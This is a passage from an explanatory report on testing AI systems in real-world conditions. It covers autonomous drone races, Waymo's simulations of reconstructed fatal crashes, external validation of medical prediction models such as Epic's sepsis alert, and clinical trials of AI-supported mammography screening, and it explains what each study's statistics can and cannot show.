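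No judge used the algorithm in this study. The simulations follow its ranking exactly, and a real judge would sometimes overrule it.

The same gap appears in medicine whenever a test's result decides who gets a further test. If a radiologist calls a mammogram normal, the woman usually has no biopsy, so a small cancer may stay hidden for years. A program that flags her image will seem to have raised a false alarm. Following patients long enough to see who falls ill fixes much of this, but waiting doesn't help in the bail case because it can't show what a jailed person would have done if released.

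### Drone races

Drone racing is a physical contest with a clear outcome. Drones fly through a series of gates, and human pilots steer using goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. In 2022 an autonomous drone called Swift, built at the University of Zurich, raced three champion pilots and won 15 of 25 races, a result published in *Nature* in 2023. It also set the fastest time. The win count alone is weak evidence that Swift was better than the pilots, because an evenly matched drone would win at least 15 of 25 races about one time in five.

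Swift raced on an indoor track with a known layout. Its developers had trained it to account for errors in its position estimates, which they measured with a motion-capture system, a set of external cameras that track a drone's position. The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned external aids such as motion capture, as well as precise measurement of the course. They also supplied the drones, chose the hall and set out the track. Each drone had one forward-looking camera and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, from Delft University of Technology.

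Much of the setup was still fixed. The track had eleven square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide, and the drone carried a map of them. It found its position by detecting the gates' corners in the camera image and matching them to the map. A small neural network, trained in simulation, then set the power of each motor 500 times a second. During training, the developers randomly varied the simulated drone's properties so that the network would still work if the real drone behaved slightly differently. The drone reached about 100 km/h.

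The Delft drone beat three world-champion pilots in successive knockout heats, but none of those heats allows a comparison of two completed runs. The official results give the drone's times in the quarter-final and semi-final as 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, with no times for its opponents, and give no time for either side in the final. In their other heats, the human pilots who finished took between 19.71 and 24.07 seconds. This suggests that the drone was faster, although a pilot whose opponent has crashed has good reason to slow down. The drone was also the best of several machines, and two other AI teams lost their quarter-finals to human pilots without recording a time.

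Bahnam and colleagues are unusually open about what made their drone crash:

- Hard turns pushed the accelerometer past its limit of 16 times gravity, after which the drone misjudged where it was. This caused both crashes in seven flights by the controller that won the time trial.
- Camera cables bent under acceleration and touched other electronics, which corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten flights. Two of those flights ended in crashes, though the drone once completed the course with half its images corrupted.
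- The drone had no means of detecting other aircraft. In a race between four AI drones it flew into a slower one while lapping it.

The team addressed the accelerometer problem by having the software substitute predicted values when the readings became implausible, and the next three flights succeeded. That is weak evidence that the fix worked, since a drone that still crashed half the time would complete three flights in a row one time in eight. The system also depended on the gates' shape because its vision software searched for rectangles, whereas a human pilot can adapt to a round gate without training.

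The developers could also trade speed for reliability. Their most reliable controller took around 23 seconds and succeeded in 88.4% of 43 flights, but they raced their fastest one against the human pilots. That choice makes sense in a knockout, where a crash loses one heat, but not with a passenger on board. The winning time is therefore weak evidence of how well such a system would do a job in which finishing safely is the main requirement.

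The result went the other way in January 2026, when the human champion MinChan Kim beat a drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi in a best-of-nine final. The organiser's press release, ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026), gives the fastest autonomous lap as 12.032 seconds, by the institute's drone. The Delft team's best was 12.832. The final stood at four wins each when the drone hit a gate in the last race, according to Khaleej Times' *بذكاء الإنسان وإصراره.. "مينتشان كيم" يهزم الطائرات ذاتية القيادة في أبوظبي*. Kim often let the drone lead early while he flew clean lines, and its occasional crashes kept him level.

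Aisha Al Shehhi, a researcher at the institute, told the newspaper that Kim could recover after a collision but her team's drone could not. She also said that lighting the drone had not trained on could affect its camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb its sensors until it lost control. A race against one opponent already exposes the drone to some of that turbulence. In a four-drone race the same day, two drones hit gates almost at once, another spiralled off course, and only one finished cleanly.

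Autonomous systems' success in air racing has not carried over directly to car racing. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that in the same organiser's 2024 car event, the best autonomous cars were 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat, though lap times improved drastically the following season.

The Delft team's records show how testing machines in simulation can mislead. Simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not properly reproduce errors in what the drone saw.

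### Reconstructed fatal crashes

Researchers cannot stage fatal car crashes with real people, and waiting for enough of them to happen would take too long. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) cites estimates that it would take more than 10 billion miles of driving to show an effect on deaths. The team, all from Waymo, instead recreated past crashes on a computer and replaced one of the drivers with the company's driving software.

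Waymo started with all 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them from police reports, photographs, witness statements and similar records, without knowing who had commissioned the work or why. Waymo then excluded vehicles unlike its own, such as large trucks, and places where its cars did not drive at the time, including roads with speed limits above 45 miles per hour. That left 72 crashes, with 91 vehicles that its software could replace in simulation. In 52 simulations the software replaced the initiator, the road user whose unexpected move started the conflict. In the other 39 it replaced the responder, who had to react.

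In the initiator's role, the software avoided every crash. This is unsurprising for crashes that began with speeding or running a red light, because the software obeys speed limits and red lights. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and reduced the severity of four others. In the remaining three, another vehicle hit it from behind, as in the original crash.

The drivers that Waymo's system replaced set a low standard. Police had reported that many of those involved were impaired, and others may have been sleepy or distracted. A follow-up first released in 2022, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, therefore added a model of a sober driver whose eyes are always on the danger. The Waymo researchers call this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict", and stress that no real person drives like this all the time.

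The simulation begins with Waymo's software driving. When another road user does something surprising, such as turning across the car's path, the model takes over. Its response time varies with how quickly evidence builds up that the original expectation was wrong, and the researchers fitted this relationship to data from real drivers in crashes and near-crashes. The model then brakes, or brakes and swerves, about as hard as people do in emergencies, reaching full braking in roughly 0.3 seconds.

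Of the 36 responder cases that were avoidable at all, Waymo's software prevented 20 by ordinary defensive driving, for instance by slowing early. The model got the benefit of that too, since it took over the same car at the same speed. The contest was therefore about the other 16, which required emergency action:

| | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes avoided, of 16 | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
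| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software avoided two more crashes than the model. Both avoided crashing in all seven emergencies involving pedestrians, cyclists or head-on approaches, but in the nine intersection cases the software avoided five crashes and the model three. The injury estimates give somewhat more support for the software's advantage. In each of the six cases where at least one side crashed, the software had the lower estimated injury risk, mostly because it reacted sooner. In three of those six, the model had not begun to brake or steer before impact.

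That makes the modelled response time very important. At 45 miles per hour, a car covers about four metres in 0.2 seconds, which can be the difference between a collision and a near miss. The model uses a single estimate of response time for each situation, but some real attentive drivers would react sooner and others later. Sharing the car's approach can also put the model at a disadvantage. In one crash, the original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit, while Waymo's software drove at the limit. The model was therefore given the higher speed, and its injury risk was slightly worse than the original driver's.

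Waymo built the software, the simulator and the human model, and then ran the contest, so it could have made choices that favoured its own system. As precautions, besides using a firm that didn't know its purpose, it started from every fatal crash in the area, ran the same software version as its commercial service, and assumed slow processing times for its own system. These steps reduce the room for favourable choices, but they don't replace a repeat of the test by someone with no stake in the result, which would need Waymo's cooperation. The drone racers' experience also shows that a simulator is most likely to overstate a machine's abilities in perception. Waymo's simulator imitates sensor noise and delays, and Waymo checked it against a real vehicle, but it would have to reproduce rare failures of perception to get crash rates right.

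Scanlon and colleagues published the comparison at an engineering congress in April 2026, using the same figures from the 2022 study. Waymo (2022) also used the attentive-driver model in a wider testing programme and reported that its system's performance was comparable to or better than the model's.

Even an independent repeat would share the test's most serious limit, which is that every case began with a fatal crash that happened while people were driving. The sample therefore leaves out the far more numerous situations in which human drivers coped, perhaps by waving another driver through or steering around displaced cones. If a machine would fail in those situations, this test would not count it. The 2021 study acknowledges that its crashes may differ from those that widely deployed driverless cars would have, and warns against treating its results as a comprehensive estimate of safety.

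## The same system tested in a new place

Waymo's reconstructed crashes all came from one Arizona city. A hospital buying a diagnostic program usually has similarly limited evidence, a score from tests on other hospitals' patients. External validation checks whether the program scores as well in a new place.

The score can change for many reasons. *Transforming sepsis management*, a 2025 review, mentions differences in patients, medical practice and data quality. The new hospital's patients may be older, or its scanner may produce darker images. Its laboratory may return blood tests hours later, so software that reads the medical record has fewer results to use. The disease may be ten times rarer. Doctors may also act earlier, which matters if the program is meant to warn them.

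Studies of this kind usually report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested them on other X-rays from those two sources and on X-rays from a network of hospitals in Indiana. The three sources provided 158,323 X-rays in total.

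The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two, but only 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the hospitals apart. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images counted as pneumonia, against 1.2% at NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without considering the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.861. A network could easily learn such a rule, since one trained to name the hospital was right for over 99.9% of the images from these two. Technicians' metal markers in the corner of the image helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

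The network scored 0.931 on the pooled test, but when it was tested on each training hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. Pooling had made the network look better than it was at either hospital, so the fall to 0.815 in Indiana doesn't mean that it read X-rays worse there.

Zech and colleagues confirmed this by varying how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. In each training set they built, 5% of all patients had pneumonia, but the rates at the two hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the network scored 0.899 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana.

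This is a mismatch of population or site, and a local test in Indiana would have revealed it, as it did for the researchers. But Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the true AUC there could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. Record-keeping also contributed to the gap in prevalence, because the software that labelled Mount Sinai's images counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

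Tests would miss some shortcuts however many hospitals they covered. Zech and colleagues give the example of a network that detects a collapsed lung by recognizing the tube doctors insert to treat it. Hospitals everywhere use these tubes, so the network could score well at new ones too. But it would still miss patients who had not yet been treated, and they are the ones who need the diagnosis.

### When the disease is rarer

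A positive result can mean something quite different at a new site even if the program is exactly as accurate there. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% (it flags 90% of sick patients) and a specificity of 90% (it clears 90% of healthy ones). These are the results for 1,000 patients:

| | 10% have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients flagged | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
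| Chance that a flag is correct | 90/180 = 50% | 9/108 = about 8% |

If prevalence is *p*, the chance that a flag is correct is sensitivity × *p* divided by (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues took a network trained only at Mount Sinai and set its alarm threshold to catch 95% of cases at each site. Of the patients it flagged, 48% had pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 1.4% did at NIH. Most of this difference arose because pneumonia was rarer at NIH. The network also had a higher false-alarm rate there, but even with Mount Sinai's rate, only about 2% of its flags at NIH would have been correct. An AUC doesn't reflect this effect because it doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

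### A sepsis alarm trained on doctors' reactions

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, which supplies medical-record software to more than half of US hospitals, sells a model that scores each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospitals.

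Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%). About 12% of those alerts were correct. Alerting on a random 18% of hospitalisations would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model, which caught 33%, was only slightly better than chance.

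Doctors had already recognised most of the cases the system caught. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts.

The explanation is mainly what Epic trained the model to predict. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis, so it may do poorly on the cases they overlook. Wong and colleagues used a definition closer to the official US criteria and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted.

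Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on a definition of little clinical use. Results elsewhere also varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external tests with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83.

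The main mismatch here is that the system predicted the wrong target. A hospital testing it locally before use would have caught this only if it had used its own definition of sepsis and counted only warnings that came before the doctors acted. A hospital that copied Epic's definition might well have reproduced Epic's score.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. In Thailand's screening programme, nurses photograph the eye and send the image to a specialist, who is usually elsewhere. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* says a result could take up to 10 weeks, while Google's program could give one in 10 minutes.

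In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses used the program at 11 Thai clinics. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images and designed it to reject poor ones. But the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The program also had to upload each image, and one nurse said her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours because the internet was slow.

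*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), an earlier test on Thai patients, used 25,326 images from the same national programme. All of them were gradable, so the test could not have revealed the rejections. Leaving out rejected images can make a program look much more useful than it is. If a program detects 90% of the sick patients whose images it accepts, but rejects a fifth of all patients' images, it finds only 72% of sick patients on its own, assuming that sick and healthy patients' images are equally likely to be rejected.

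The mismatch was in the conditions at the clinics. A local accuracy test would have missed it, but a one-day trial in a single clinic would probably have revealed it, since about ten of the first 50 photographs would have failed. The fieldwork was itself a local trial before wide use, with patients who had agreed to take part under medical supervision. As one result, the team changed the procedure so that eye specialists first looked at rejected images alongside the patient's records, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

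The program's accuracy held up well in Thai clinics, though a program can be accurate even where the clinic works poorly. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites. Google and a Bangkok hospital funded the study. The program caught 91.4% of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and their specificity was nearly the same.

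### Do newer models hold up better?

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It beat the old version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86 was about right this time.

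The sites still differed considerably when the researchers set the alarm at each to catch 60% of cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to trigger an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its flags were correct than Oregon's, where sepsis was more than three times as common. In the last row, a flag counts as correct if sepsis developed at any time during the stay. Staff who wanted warnings of sepsis within the next 12 hours would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one.

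The test left out patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, because the model is unreliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases, so the exclusion matters as much here as the rejected photographs did in Thailand.

All four health systems had first adjusted the model to their own patients. The study is therefore good evidence that the adjusted version works reasonably well in several places, but it doesn't show how the model performs without that adjustment. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

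Another sepsis model has held up well in a new place. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch, developed by Duke University's health system, on 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at all four sites. The test was large and took place in a different kind of hospital, but it used past records and Duke researchers took part. Emergency departments may also be the easier setting, since Wong, Currey and colleagues found that Epic's new model did better at hospitals where more sepsis began before admission. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, says that results like Sepsis Watch's are still uncommon.

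A new kind of user can affect a chatbot's performance as much as a new hospital can. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes a study in which chatbots identified medical problems with 95% accuracy in the lab but did worse than a Google search when volunteers asked the questions. Hospital records can't reproduce this drop in performance, so testing for it requires real users.

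The newer evidence is more encouraging than the 2021 result, but local testing is still necessary. Even the models that did well had been tested at only a few sites, and nobody could have worked out Michigan's alarm threshold from Emory's.

### Local validation and drift

A hospital can do most of a local validation before any doctor sees the program's output:

- It defines the outcome itself, using something other than the developer's labels, and sets a deadline after which a warning is too late to help.
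- It runs the program silently on recent records or current patients, with the alerts switched off.
- It counts every eligible patient, including those for whom the program gives no result.
- It chooses a threshold, then measures how many cases the program catches at that threshold and how many of its alerts are correct.
- It checks calibration, meaning whether about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% turn out to have the disease.
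- It tries the whole procedure in one ward or clinic, where slow internet and unnecessary referrals will show up.

The number of sick patients largely determines how long the test takes. If the program catches 60% of cases, a test with 39 cases has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way. With 400 cases, it is about 5 points. A hospital where 7% of patients have the disease needs to test about 5,700 patients to find 400 cases, and one where 1% have it needs to test 40,000.

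A system's performance can change after it passes the test, as patients, equipment or medical practice change. This is called drift, and replacing an X-ray machine could be enough to cause it. Staff can check the number of alerts and rejected images every week without waiting for diagnoses. A sudden change in either number is a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen. The hospital still has to repeat the accuracy test periodically and after any change to the software or equipment.

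Repeating the test is harder once doctors are responding to the alerts. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents sepsis, the records will show a false alarm. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, about the introduction of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns that retraining must account for this feedback. A real false alarm could also be counted as correct in the 2026 Epic study, because its definition of sepsis required doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and the alert itself could prompt those orders. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change significantly after the new model was introduced, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the problem. The researchers would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

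Testing a system locally mostly takes staff time and causes delay, and both vary too much between hospitals for a single price to mean much. In the 2026 study, sites collected between two and 17 months of data, and the analysis took about four weeks. The work also required people who could extract the records, define sepsis in code and interpret the results, and a small clinic may have nobody who can do this. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without any validation of their own. Singh argued for more open-source models, which outsiders could test more easily and hospitals could switch off if they proved useless. Skipping the test can also create work for staff. At Michigan, they would have had to evaluate about eight flagged patients for each case of sepsis the original model found.

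## Clinical trials of screening with less human reading

Running a program silently in a hospital shows how accurate it is there, but not what happens to patients once staff rely on it. Breast screening has some of the best evidence on this, because researchers have used AI in working screening programmes to reduce how much radiologists read. In the largest completed trial, radiologists did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with no sign that they missed more. But at least one radiologist still read every woman's images, and the evidence for letting software clear mammograms by itself is weaker.

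### Double reading and interval cancers

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read each mammogram separately. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in Germany, if either radiologist finds the images suspicious, a consensus conference that includes a head radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The second reading catches some cancers that the first misses, but it takes a lot of radiologists' time, and radiologists are scarce. Screening finds cancer in only about 5 of every 1,000 Swedish women, so nearly all the mammograms radiologists read are from healthy women.

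An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening round. Some interval cancers were visible on the mammogram, while others were too small to see or had not yet formed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that readers could have spotted 20–30% of interval cancers. Researchers count interval cancers because the number of cancers found at screening can be misleading. A programme can raise that number by finding tumours that would never have caused harm, but this would not reduce interval cancers.

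### MASAI: one radiologist for most women

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the AI-supported reading in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. A program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. After reading the images themselves, they switched on marks showing the areas the program had flagged as suspicious.

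Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported the final results after two years of follow-up. The table combines them with the earlier counts:

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
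| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20%, so the researchers had to rule out a rate of interval cancers 1.2 times as high as under double reading. The observed ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because 1.18 is below 1.20, AI-supported reading passed, but it would have failed with a margin of 15%.

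The same interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so it doesn't prove the 12% reduction that ecancer and others reported. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly calls the reduction nonsignificant. In absolute terms, there were 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI-supported reading (confidence interval, 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more), according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

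The trial was too small to show whether AI reduces interval cancers. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial at Swedish rates would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Hernström and colleagues aimed for 100,000 because that was enough to test the 20% margin.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but hard to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers (screen-detected plus interval) that screening found. Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, but after two years doctors knew of 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 are probably cancers that double reading will find at the next round, and some may reflect a chance difference between the groups. Others may be overdiagnosed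 cancers, which would never have caused trouble. If the extra detection had prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4% (338 of 431).

The types of cancer found give some reassurance about overdiagnosis. AI-supported reading found no more low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, and it found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 under standard reading. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade (100 compared with 67). The European panel thinks the overall pattern suggests real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. That is plausible, but the next screening round will be a better test, because if AI-supported reading found cancers earlier, fewer should appear in that group in the next round. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told AuntMinnie that her team plans to study that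 round (*AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*).

The low number of false alarms also depended on the radiologists. Transpara marked 655 examinations as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. Recalling them all would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 in the AI group, and most of those additional women probably had no cancer. MASAI therefore supports using this program with radiologists who are willing to reject its warnings, but it doesn't show how the program would perform without them.

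### ScreenTrustCAD: AI in place of a reader

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, tested a different program, Insight MMG, as an independent reader at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and the program each read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing one another's verdicts. If any of the three found something abnormal, two radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then work out what each combination of first readers would have found:

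| First readers | Cases for discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

One radiologist and the program together found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with slightly fewer recalls. The program alone found 2% fewer than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 7% fewer to 4% more, well within the trial's 15% margin. It caught 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal and missed 23 that at least one of them had flagged.

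"AI alone" refers only to the first reading, since two radiologists still discussed every case the program flagged. Under that strategy, no human would have read the other 52,419 examinations (94%), although two radiologists did read them in the trial.

This makes the 47% drop in recalls uncertain. The radiologists in the discussion had the AI's findings, but Dembrower and colleagues think these radiologists tended to dismiss cases flagged only by the AI because they knew two colleagues had seen nothing wrong. The researchers argue that this made the AI look worse at finding cancer than it was. It may also have made the AI's recall rate look better, since a panel without those two opinions might recall more women.

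Dembrower and colleagues also excluded 2,763 women with breast implants from the trial because nobody had validated the software for them. They set the software's alarm threshold using older images from two Stockholm hospitals, including their own. A clinic that adopted AI-only first reading would need radiologists to read the mammograms of women with implants.

### AITIC: no radiologist for low-risk images

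In 2026, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the AITIC trial in *Nature Medicine*, in which software cleared most mammograms without a radiologist. The trial took place in Córdoba, Spain, and used the same version of Transpara as MASAI. The software classed examinations scoring 1 to 7 as normal, whereas in MASAI one radiologist read them. Two radiologists read the rest with AI support. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast* describes the trial in detail.

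The program cleared 19,917 of 31,301 examinations, which cut the reading by 63.6%. The AI strategy found 228 cancers, 15.2% more than the 198 found by ordinary double reading. Recalls rose by 14.8%, from 4.8% of women to 5.5%. That exceeded the 5% non-inferiority margin, so OncoDaily is right that the recall rate failed the test, although Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that it was non-inferior. The published rates imply that the AI strategy recalled about 220 more women to find 30 more cancers. The AI strategy in MASAI had recalled 83 more women to find 76 more cancers.

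AITIC was a paired trial, so the researchers applied both strategies to every woman's images. Radiologists therefore also read the cleared images in the ordinary way, and this revealed 11 cancers that the program would have missed, or about one for every 1,800 cleared examinations. Most were subtle, and ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) reports that 91% of the 11 had been spotted by only one of the two ordinary readers.

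ScreenPoint Medical, which makes Transpara, compares these 11 cancers with the 54 that only the AI strategy found. The fair comparison is 24 against 54, because radiologists using the AI also missed 13 cancers that ordinary reading caught. The extra cancers came from the images that two radiologists read with AI support. Clearing images unread saved work but missed 11 cancers. If radiologists had also read the cleared images, they might have found those 11 as well, so the rise in detection is not evidence that clearing images unread is safe.

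Nine of the 11 missed cancers were in women who had digital breast tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles to build a layered image. That is about one missed cancer per 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis examinations, compared with one per 5,400 for ordinary mammograms. The numbers are small, but a split this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time if the risk were the same for both. A clinic would have better grounds for clearing ordinary mammograms this way, although recalls rose for those examinations.

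A paired trial can't compare rates of interval cancer between strategies, because doctors investigate suspicious findings from either one and no group of women relies on the program alone. The count of 11 also excludes cancers that both strategies missed. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), which scored old mammograms on the same scale of 1 to 10, suggests that there would be some. Only 26 of 949 cancers found at screening had scored 7 or less, compared with 109 of 305 interval cancers. Many of those 109 were probably invisible at the time, and human readers had not acted on them either, so they don't prove that clearing images unread would cause more interval cancers. But a low score is much weaker evidence against a cancer that appears later than against one that radiologists can already see.

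ScreenPoint Medical itself notes that neither Transpara's US clearance nor its European certificate covers clearing images without a radiologist. A clinic that routinely did this would give the program more authority than regulators have approved.

### Other countries, other readers and deaths

MASAI used one AI program and one make of mammography machine in one region of Sweden. ScreenTrustCAD adds evidence from a different program and make of machine, but it was also Swedish. There is some support from other countries. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes AI-STREAM, a study in Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. With AI support, detection rose from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000, and recalls did not change significantly. *AI breast cancer screening detects 10% more cases whilst cutting radiologist workload* (Pickover, 2026) reports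 a British trial that detected 10.4% more cancers with AI.

The results all point in the same direction, but they don't give a single reliable estimate of AI's effect. The 2026 review pooled MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and AI-STREAM and got a ratio of 1.13, with a confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.55, but advised against using it because the trials addressed different questions. A hospital needs to find the trial that matches its own reading arrangement. For a country with single reading, the Korean trial, AI-STREAM, is more relevant than MASAI because AI there adds to the human reading instead of replacing some of it.

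The readers were also experienced. All but two of MASAI's 16 radiologists had read screening mammograms for more than five years, and those in the Stockholm study had a median of 17 years' experience. Novices might gain more from the program's marks, but they might also be less willing to reject them. In MASAI, detection was 20% higher with AI in the first 80,000 women and 29% higher in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues think this difference may reflect radiologists getting used to the program.

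None of these trials has shown that AI saves lives. Fewer large tumours and interval cancers should eventually mean fewer deaths, but MASAI did not prove a reduction in interval cancers, and two years is too short to measure deaths from breast cancer. A much larger British trial is under way, with nearly 700,000 women and 30 planned sites, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. It will test whether one specialist with AI can replace two for most scans, and a specialist will still see every scan.

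### Diabetic eye disease: a diagnosis without a doctor

Regulators have already allowed software to screen for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, without a doctor interpreting the images. The American program IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina and tells clinic staff whether to refer the patient.

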